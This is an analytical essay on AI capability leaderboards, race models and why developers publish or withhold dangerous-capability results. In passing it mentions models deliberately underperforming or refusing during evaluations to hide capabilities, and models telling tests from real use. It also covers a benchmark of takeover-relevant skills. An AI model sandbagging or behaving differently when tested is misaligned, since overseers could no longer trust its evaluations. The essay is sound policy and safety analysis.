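Drug companies and laboratories will pay for a model that can plan an experiment or explain why one failed. The lawful market for help making a virus more dangerous is small, made up of customers such as some vaccine researchers. A developer could hardly advertise first place in weapons-related virology the way Alias Robotics advertises first place on Cybench.

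Commercially useful and dangerous knowledge of biology overlap. A model that gets better at troubleshooting ordinary virology for paying customers will probably also do better on the Virology Capabilities Test, whether or not its developer cares about the score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic charge for biology skill while trying to keep the harmful part from the general public.

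OpenAI also separates the two. Its GPT-6 Astra announcement presented biology as science and health, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, has the tests for high and critical biological danger. The scores in the Astra announcement also show much larger gains in hacking than in biology and medicinal chemistry:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
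| Hacking | ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| Hacking | ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Hacking | ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Hacking | SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Hacking | SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Biology and chemistry | GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Biology and chemistry | MedChemBench | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Biology and chemistry | LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

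OpenAI built the test on recent flaws because the models might have seen older ones in training. Astra scored seven times as high as its predecessor on this test, so the hacking gain is probably in large part real skill.

The contrast with biology is weak evidence that OpenAI put more effort into the skill that companies compete on. A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, and OpenAI chose which tests to publish. Astra also went from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, so its progress was large on at least one science test.

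### Situational awareness comes with general progress

Developers would gain little by advertising a model that can distinguish a test from real use, because customers have no obvious reason to pay for that ability. But some of the self-knowledge that falls under situational awareness is useful. OpenAI promoted Astra as three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in one evaluation, to misdescribe its own capabilities and available tools, and presented this as honest communication with users. Training a model to identify its own capabilities could conceivably help it detect tests too, although a model with the first skill may still lack the second.

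The skill has also improved without much competition for rank. On the short version of the SAD test, TakeOverBench lists scores of 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61% for GPT-4 (both June 2023 versions), 75% for o1-preview in 2024 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Larger models also tend to score higher. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the smallest scored 39%, the middle one 49% and the largest 51%.

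General competence doesn't fully explain the scores, since DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 56%. The developer's choice of training evidently matters too. But scores rose overall while SAD had no regularly updated public leaderboard, so competition for first place is unlikely to have been the main cause. A new ranking would probably do little to increase this skill, and much less than it might do to increase hacking skill.

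### The TakeOverBench exchange

When TakeOverBench's makers announced it, they said it was the one benchmark they definitely did not want developers to train for. A reader asked what would stop careless labs from doing so, and offered to bet on either side at a probability of 73%. The makers gave three replies, each of which holds better for some of the site's nine benchmarks than for others.

*Releasing TakeOverBench.com* argues that many of the dangerous skills have little commercial value. This is largely right for hazardous biology and for recognising tests, but wrong for Cybench, which Alias Robotics uses to sell its products, and for MLE-bench, which measures the ability to develop AI systems. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* also says that the site's makers don't think the labs are trying to seize power, but demand from ordinary customers is enough reason for a developer to improve a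 dangerous skill.

The makers replied that developers already train for the benchmarks that have economic value. If so, one more website may make little difference. But the multitask model concerns the size of the reward, so a developer that already cares about a score could care more if it attracted more attention. The reply also fits poorly with the site's presentation of those scores as a warning.

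The makers' remaining argument is that the site only collects existing scores. This is convincing for Cybench, which they chose partly because it already had an active leaderboard. It is weaker for SAD, which had no ranking, because the makers' own list of 23 models with their scores is close to being one. But developers have little reason to compete on situational awareness, since it has low commercial value.

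On balance, the replies make a reasonable case for this site. It also appears to have had little influence on developers so far, since none of its nine benchmarks is in the score tables of OpenAI's Astra announcement. The replies would not justify a prominent new leaderboard for hacking, because hacking skill has many buyers and the ranking could be the first of its kind.

The makers supported their case for informing the public by citing a rise in awareness of existential risk from about 8% to 24%, but that rise came before the site could have contributed. They conceded that the overall benefit was "not obvious".

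### How to isolate the effect of a ranking

None of these cases isolates the effect of ranking. Alias Robotics would want a better hacking model even if Cybench had no leaderboard, and OpenAI's customers asked it directly for fewer refusals. Publishing a test can also inspire people without any ranking. In 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) reported that a description of its evaluations in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 had inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal by planning and carrying out its own steps.

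The evidence for that link is unusually direct, because it came from a written exchange with the program's author, Toran Bruce Richards. But ARC Evals thought a similar project would have appeared soon anyway, and noted that LangChain, another tool for building such agents, had been developed earlier and independently. ARC Evals left transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' weaknesses out of its report, although its best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk overall.

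A study of ranking would have to separate it from both customer demand and publication. Researchers could take benchmarks whose tasks were already public before a leaderboard opened, and compare the growth in scores before and after the opening with growth on similar tests that had no ranking:

effect = (ranked growth after − ranked growth before) − (unranked growth after − unranked growth before)

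Suppose that scores on the ranked test rose by 2 points a month before the leaderboard opened and 5 afterwards, while scores on the unranked tests went from 2 points a month to 4. The estimated effect of the ranking would be the 3-point increase on the ranked test minus the 2-point increase on the others, or 1 point a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 3. The difference between the two estimates can be large in practice. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, so any leaderboard that opened just before its release would have appeared to have a large effect in a before-and-after comparison.

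Epoch AI's collection already has some of the data, including public leaderboards such as Cybench and private tests run by AISI and OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds a possible comparison series, FrontierCyber, on which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But the published scores are a poor basis for the study because some testers gave models one attempt and others gave them up to 16. Researchers would need to rerun old and new models with the same harness and number of attempts. They would also need to avoid tests on which models already score near the maximum, because growth there slows regardless of what developers do. Epoch AI considers Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated.

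The comparison test is harder to choose. If a ranking leads a developer to memorise answers, scores will rise on the ranked test but not on a similar private one, and the study will detect the effect. If the ranking leads the developer to build real hacking skill, scores will rise on both tests, and the estimated effect will be close to zero in the case that matters most. The study therefore needs a second comparison, with a skill that improves with general progress but not much with hacking practice, such as answering chemistry questions.

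Organisations tend to open leaderboards when a skill is starting to improve quickly, which would make rankings look more influential than they are. Several benchmark makers could correct for this by agreeing to open their leaderboards in a random order over a year or two. Even then, a small effect would be hard to detect because only a handful of companies train the strongest models. To test whether rankings draw effort away from safety, researchers would need to know how developers divide their staff and computing power, and would probably have to get those figures from the companies in confidence.

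## How seeing rivals' scores changes a race

Developers can see from a ranking how far ahead or behind they are, which could change how carefully they work even if none of them trains for the ranked test. Two formal models of technology races cover when this knowledge makes a disaster more likely. Their results differ, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about how reliably the best team wins.

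### When the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

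Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only with a safety level below s − 0.2, so winning is worth at most about s − 0.2 to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × s. These values are equal when s is 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by cutting its own precautions to overtake the leader. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

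If each team knows only its own capability, it has to choose a safety level without knowing how close the rival is. With two teams, the best choice is c ÷ (1 + enmity), again up to 1. The table compares the two cases for a leader with a capability of 1.5 and an enmity of 1:

| Rival's capability | Gap | Disaster risk, capabilities private | Disaster risk, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 25% | 90% |
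| 1.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 25% | 0% |

At this level of enmity, publication makes the race safer only if the rival has less than half the leader's capability. If enmity is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the disaster risk is 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. It would be 0% if the teams didn't even know their own capabilities, because each would then have an even chance of winning and too little to gain from cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That case hardly applies to a leaderboard today, because a developer can test its own model, so the useful comparison is between private and public capabilities.

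Under the paper's formulas, making capabilities public can reduce the danger, although the abstract states that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the risk is 78% with private capabilities and 67% with public ones. Capabilities in this race are so low that any team cuts most of its precautions if it can't see its rivals' capabilities, but a team keeps more of them if it can see that it has a comfortable lead.

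Increasing the number of teams from two to five also narrows the average gap between the top two, from 0.67 to 0.33 when µ is 2. If enmity is 1, five teams raise the risk to about 67%, whether capabilities are private or public. Secrecy offers almost no protection here because each team already assumes that one of its four rivals is probably close.

### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and speed but allow the weaker side to win by luck. Their published paper is about two states developing a dangerous military technology, while an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was specifically about AI. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then

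chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The new variable, m, measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever its score. As m grows, the race approaches the earlier model, in which the side with the higher score always wins.

Most of the model needs a computer to solve, but an exact tie is simple enough to solve by hand. If a state cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by m × x ÷ 4. Winning rather than losing is worth enmity × s to it. The cut also costs it x ÷ 2, because it wins half the time and its technology is now more likely to fail. The gain and the cost balance when s = 2 ÷ (m × enmity), again up to 1. With an enmity of 0.9, this gives:

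| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a lead of 0.2 in k wins | Disaster risk in an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

A tie that both sides can see is dangerous only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. When luck matters enough, neither side gains much by cutting corners, so both keep taking safety precautions.

Secrecy creates a different danger, because a weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may cut its precautions in a race it has little hope of winning, and it sometimes wins by luck. If capabilities were public, it would know that the effort was probably futile. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this benefit outweighed the danger from near-ties when m was below about 6, but that public capabilities were riskier than private ones when m was higher. As in the earlier model,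 states that didn't know their own capabilities were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production without proving it. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. A credible count might have prevented much of this buildup. They use the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 to show that credible information can also speed up a race. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months.

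These examples illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. The two races involved the same rivals in the same month, and Sputnik was also evidence about Soviet rockets, so it is hard to treat one race as a case of secrecy and the other as a case of openness. The missile example does suggest a use for independent testing. A developer's self-reported score could mislead rivals much as Khrushchev's boast did, and an outside test could correct it.

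A wide gap may also fail to calm the race if the rivals are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a laggard that, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, holds off on using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

### A clear leader and a crowded top

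In Booz Allen's September ranking, Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next AI model scored 49. If those scores measured positions in the whole race, both race models would predict that publishing them made the race safer, unless enmity between developers was very high. The developer in second place would learn that dropping its precautions was unlikely to close the gap, and the leader would learn that it had enough of a lead to delay for more safety work.

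BB Arena's top three solved 22, 21 and 21 tasks. From these scores, each developer would learn that a little more speed could put it in the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is the most dangerous kind of information. In the model with luck, it is dangerous only if a slight lead is likely to decide who wins.

A ranking can also have both a clear leader and close rivals below it. Two AI models tied for fourth place on Booz Allen's index, with scores of 38. In the formal models, only the winner gets a prize, but customers and investors also care which company is second or fourth, so developers below a clear leader may still race each other.

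Whether AI is a decisive race depends partly on what developers believe. A small lead isn't worth much danger if they expect customers to switch whenever a better model appears, but it could seem worth a lot if they expect the first company to automate AI research to stay ahead permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and secrecy near the end. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected. By the paper's reasoning, this strengthens the case for secrecy.

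### How real rankings differ from the models

Neither model includes error in the scores. In the second model, luck affects who wins, but when capabilities are public, both sides know them exactly. A leaderboard gives only an estimate. If two equally skilled AI systems each solve about half of 100 tasks, chance alone will put them at least five points apart about half the time. Chance can also hide a real lead. Developers who understand this will react less to a small gap than either model predicts, while those who look only at the rank may react to a difference that doesn't exist. A publisher could make that mistake less likely by grouping systems whose scores are too close to separate.

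Rivals know a lot about each other before any ranking appears. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and competitors can usually buy access and run their own tests. For a released model, a leaderboard mostly makes existing information easier to compare. It would reveal more about an unreleased model or a developer that had not published its cyber scores.

The models also treat capability as one quantity, whereas a capability ranking covers one skill. A company could lead in hacking while falling behind in most of what its customers pay for. But hacking scores carry some information about general progress. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its hacking skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival that sees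 a jump in a hacking score may reasonably infer that the developer has made progress in those areas too.

Real developers can also do more than choose a safety level. Both models fix each side's capability at the start, so a side can gain ground only by giving up some safety. A real developer that learns it is behind can hire people, buy more computing power or start a training run earlier. Some of these responses would speed up the race without reducing the safety work on any particular AI system. The models are therefore little help in estimating how much a ranking might lead companies to spend in total.

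They also assume, at least at first, that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI poorly, because companies in second and third place release models too. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions also count, and the risk rose. In an exact tie with m at 6 and enmity at 0.9, the risk goes from 63% to 80% if both sides' precautions count equally. Each side bears the full disadvantage of slowing down but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer precautions.

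In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that AI companies' behaviour contradicts the earlier model, because the companies publish their results and still invest significantly in safety. This is a fair objection to the idea that openness always leads to a race to the bottom. But these companies might have invested more in safety if they had known less about their rivals, and nobody has measured that difference. The three researchers also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

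### Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's response

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 is a useful test case because the model was unreleased and the claimed lead was large. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues reported a much bigger difference when they tested whether the models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

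Anthropic gave access only to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and it withheld details of unrepaired flaws. These precautions made misuse harder but did little to hide the advance from competitors, who could see from the scores alone that it was large. Google, which trains competing models, was one of the launch partners. Anthropic also described a race in its warning, writing that such capabilities would soon spread and that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI.

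A week later, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to help analyse compiled software without its source code.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. The interview appeared in Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), released on April 21, a week after the expansion. The remark is evidence of how Altman wanted listeners to see the announcement, but not of whether OpenAI had changed its plans. Altman also had a commercial reason to play down a competitor's lead.

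There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, although the timing fits. OpenAI had launched the programme as a pilot on February 5, two months before the April expansion, with $10 million in credits for defenders and an invitation-only option for researchers who needed more permissive models (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It also predicted at the time that several companies would soon offer models with strong cyber skills. Expanding the programme in April would have been a natural next step even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

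OpenAI explained in April that it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months, and didn't mention Mythos Preview. The omission is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview didn't influence it, because a company has little reason to credit a competitor for its decisions. A week also seems short for training, testing and releasing a new version of a model, though it is long enough to bring an announcement forward.

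Both companies may have been responding to the same rapid progress. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the institute's earlier trend. By May, the two models were only 1.3 points apart on CyberGym.

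That small difference also makes the race models harder to apply. In early April the public could compare Mythos Preview only with released models, and saw a wide gap. OpenAI knew how its unreleased models were doing and may have concluded that it was close. So the announcement could have looked like a clear lead to outsiders but a near-tie to OpenAI, the rival whose reaction mattered most.

It is also unclear whether the expansion counts as racing. Giving more defenders access could make software safer, and OpenAI limited its more permissive model to vetted users. But GPT-5.4-Cyber gave those users new capabilities as well as wider access. Even if Anthropic's announcement caused the expansion, the benchmark scores may not have been the reason, since Anthropic also reported thousands of newly discovered flaws and its decision not to release its model in the same announcement.

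Internal schedules would be much better evidence. If OpenAI had planned the expansion for mid-April before it heard about Mythos Preview, the announcement probably didn't cause it. If staff moved it from June to April, or shortened the safety tests to do so, the case for a race effect would be much stronger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* concludes that public records can't settle the question, but it cites a clearer case from mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumour was enough to start that work, withholding a benchmark score would not always stop a rival from reacting.

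## Why developers hide dangerous capabilities, and how

A developer that expects rivals or regulators to react to its results has a reason to withhold them. But withholding results looks suspicious, and in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that suspicion alone can push companies to disclose almost everything.

### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose several companies sell products whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. If they all stay silent, buyers assume a quality of 50, so every company above 50 does better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent company is between 0 and 50, so they assume 25. The companies between 25 and 50 now publish too, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This process, which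 economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

Unravelling requires conditions that AI developers mostly don't meet, so readers can't safely treat every missing result as the worst possible one.

One condition is that disclosure doesn't reduce a company's value. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if it does, for example because the information helps a competitor. Suppose publishing takes 10 points off a company's value. A company with a quality of 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 if it publishes. It also gets 10 if it stays silent, because the silent companies range from 0 to 20 and average 10. Every company below 20 therefore stays silent, and buyers can't tell which of them are better.

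Buyers also have to know that the company has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad news can hide among companies that have no news. If half of the companies in the example have never measured their quality, those that measured it at less than about 41 will stay silent, even if publishing is free.

Customers and regulators can read the same score on a capability ranking in opposite ways, as they could with Mythos Preview and MDASH. A developer with a low score may want to hide it from customers, and one with a very high score may want to hide it from regulators and rivals. If everyone below 20 or above 80 withholds their score, the average silent developer is still at 50. Readers would know that a silent developer was at one extreme, but not which.

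The balance between reasons to publish a capability and reasons to hide it probably differs between skills. Developers can sell hacking skill but mostly can't sell hazardous biology skill, so readers should expect high biology scores to be missing most often.

### Why the developer with more to lose stays quiet

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding of Renmin University models a developer deciding whether to warn people about a danger it has found. The developer knows three things that its rival doesn't: whether its tests produced proof of a dangerous capability, whether its research is at an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. A warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't directly reveal how advanced the research is. Defenders who read the warning can protect themselves, but the rival also reads it and either keeps to its planned pace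 or accelerates.

When a developer shows that its AI is dangerous, a rival has reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Proof of danger makes rushing riskier, because an accident would hurt both companies. But advanced projects find dangers more often than others, so a warning also suggests that the developer is ahead, and the rival gains more from catching up with an advanced developer. Ding assumes that the rival can still contest the lead. If it couldn't, learning that the developer was ahead would discourage it from speeding up.

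An advanced developer loses more when a rival accelerates, because it has a more valuable lead. A developer that has found a danger issues a warning if

k ≤ b − K × x

where k is the cost of preparing the warning, b is what the developer gains from giving it, K is what it loses if the rival accelerates, and x is the chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate. In Ding's example, b is 4, K is 3 for advanced developers and 1 for others, and k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. If rivals never accelerated, all developers would report a third of the dangers they found. When x is 0.6061, an advanced developer gives a warning only if preparing it costs less than 2.18, while the limit for others is 3.39. Advanced developers therefore report 18.18% of their dangers and others report 28.28%.

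The rival takes this withholding into account. In the example, 70% of the developers that find a danger are advanced, and accelerating benefits the rival only if the chance that a warning came from an advanced developer is at least 60%. If rivals never accelerated, that chance would be 70%, so accelerating would benefit them. If they always accelerated, so many advanced developers would withhold warnings that the chance would fall to 44%, and accelerating would no longer benefit them. In the stable outcome, the rival accelerates after 60.61% of warnings.

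Ding then varies the example in two ways. In one, an outside body rewards warnings, which raises b from 4 to 7. In the other, b stays at 4, but a developer can also warn defenders confidentially, which reaches fewer of them and is worth 3.75 to the developer.

| | Public warnings only | Larger reward | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that advanced developers report | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25% |
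| Dangers that other developers report | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The larger reward leads to more warnings, but it also makes the rival accelerate after every one, and accidents become more likely than with no warnings. The confidential channel works better because advanced developers can use it to warn without alerting the rival. If the rival accelerated after more than 8.33% of public warnings, every advanced developer would switch to the confidential channel, and the rival would no longer have a reason to react to the remaining public warnings.

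Ding chose these figures to illustrate the model and didn't estimate them from data. The changes in risk are small compared with the example's initial accident risk of 3.6%. The conclusion that advanced developers withhold more is stronger, because it follows from their having more to lose.

Ding's model excludes direct capability scores by design, so applying it to leaderboards is an inference. If a warning came with a score that showed how advanced the developer was, the rival wouldn't have to guess. With Ding's figures, the rival would always accelerate after a warning from an advanced developer and never after one from a less advanced developer. Advanced developers would then report a twelfth of their dangers, while others would report a third. By this reasoning, attaching scores to warnings makes advanced developers report fewer dangers. But a high hacking score also attracts customers,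 which raises b, and Anthropic published both a warning and its scores when it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### What happens if publication is compulsory

If developers had to publish every danger they found, advanced developers could no longer hide theirs. A warning would then have a 70% chance of coming from an advanced developer, and the rival would accelerate after every warning.

Ding doesn't calculate the accident risk for this case, but it can be worked out from the example's figures. Each warning lets defenders cut the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, and each acceleration adds 4, so every published danger raises the risk by 1 point. Since a fifth of projects find a danger, the overall risk rises by 0.2 points. If defenders could cut the risk by 5 points instead, the overall risk would fall by 0.2 points. The example is therefore an argument against compulsory publication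 only where acceleration adds more risk than the warning lets defenders remove.

The calculation also assumes that developers keep testing as before. A developer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to test less thoroughly, and Ding acknowledges that compulsory rules could change which tests companies run.

Existing laws leave room for developers to hide dangerous capabilities. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, quotes provisions from California, New York and Illinois. These call on large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. But the provisions cover only the assessments that a developer's own safety framework calls for, so a developer with a narrow framework has less to report.

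### Tests that nobody has reported

A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability has no result to hide. The Future of Life Institute reviewed what nine companies had published about their flagship models up to June 2026. It found no mention of tests for biological and chemical risks for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and no details of such tests for Z.ai's GLM-5.

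These companies may have tested their models and kept the results private, or they may not have tested at all. Outsiders can't tell which, and in Dye's model this uncertainty stops unravelling. DeepSeek's silence is not new. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found no safety evaluation of any kind in the company's report on its earlier V3 model.

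Companies that publish a lot also leave gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic concentrated on biology when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not evaluate chemical risk. In the 2026 index, the institute found no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much more people can do with a model than without it, which is closer to the real danger than an exam score. Google did cite preliminary results from a laboratory trial in its documentation.

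Developers also publish little about the safety of AI agents, which combine a model with tools and can act with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 agents researchers identified as having the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluations.

Developers who don't publish test results hide much less when a model's weights are open, because anyone can run the missing tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of its release, when anyone could already have downloaded the weights. It found that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

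### Weak tests

A developer can also run a test without trying hard to get the model's best performance. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an analysis of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies do this and so underestimate what their models can do, and they publish too little for outsiders to judge by how much.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. None of the three fully described how the testers had elicited the model's performance, and none stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so the rest of the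 industry was probably doing worse.

The o3 report also shows how the choice of test can hide an improvement. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology.

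This was probably not a deliberate choice to hide progress. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had made another biology test harder than the original, which a company trying to keep its scores low would be unlikely to do.

Weak elicitation can have other innocent explanations. Meta ran some sensitive tests of its Muse Spark model on an isolated computer cluster without outside tools, which protects dangerous material but makes the result a lower bound on what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, describes weak elicitation among researchers with no product to protect, and warns that it undercounts the problem because it doesn't measure things like prompt quality. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also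 conceal stronger capabilities on its own, by deliberately doing worse or refusing during tests.

A weak test alone is poor evidence that a company meant to hide something. The evidence would be better if the company elicited its model's full performance for a product launch but not for a danger test of the same skill.

### Turning away outside testers

Outside testers can correct a developer's weak tests, but usually only if the developer gives them access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute before release. The model has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic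 had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

Anthropic reportedly gave similar US organisations access, so the refusal looks more like a choice about who gets access than an attempt to hide the model's abilities. Anthropic may also have had political reasons for refusing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order under which the US government would get a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. It is unclear whether that order explains Anthropic's decision. The refusal still meant that the institute could not check the US results for itself.

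Other developers were cooperating. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, and suggested that Anthropic's refusal might be a single decision rather than a policy. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had also agreed to let the US and UK bodies test their models before release.

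Governments sometimes help keep developers' refusals to give early access private. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There may be good reasons for this discretion, but it lets a developer refuse without the public knowing, and so without facing the suspicion that would push it to agree.

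When outsiders test a model, the public may learn little about the testing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers' safety reports frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and that its staff had already been using the model widely for some time before the tests were complete. OpenAI drew criticism for that delay. Companies that disclosed nothing about their timing avoided this particular criticism, which can give developers a reason to stay silent.

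### Leaving out the results

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from comparing what companies publish about their models' capabilities and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

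Wan and colleagues suggest two motives for this pattern. Capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. A hacking score can do both, so a company has some freedom to present it as a product feature and leave it out of the discussion of risk.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and scored several companies for the first time. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

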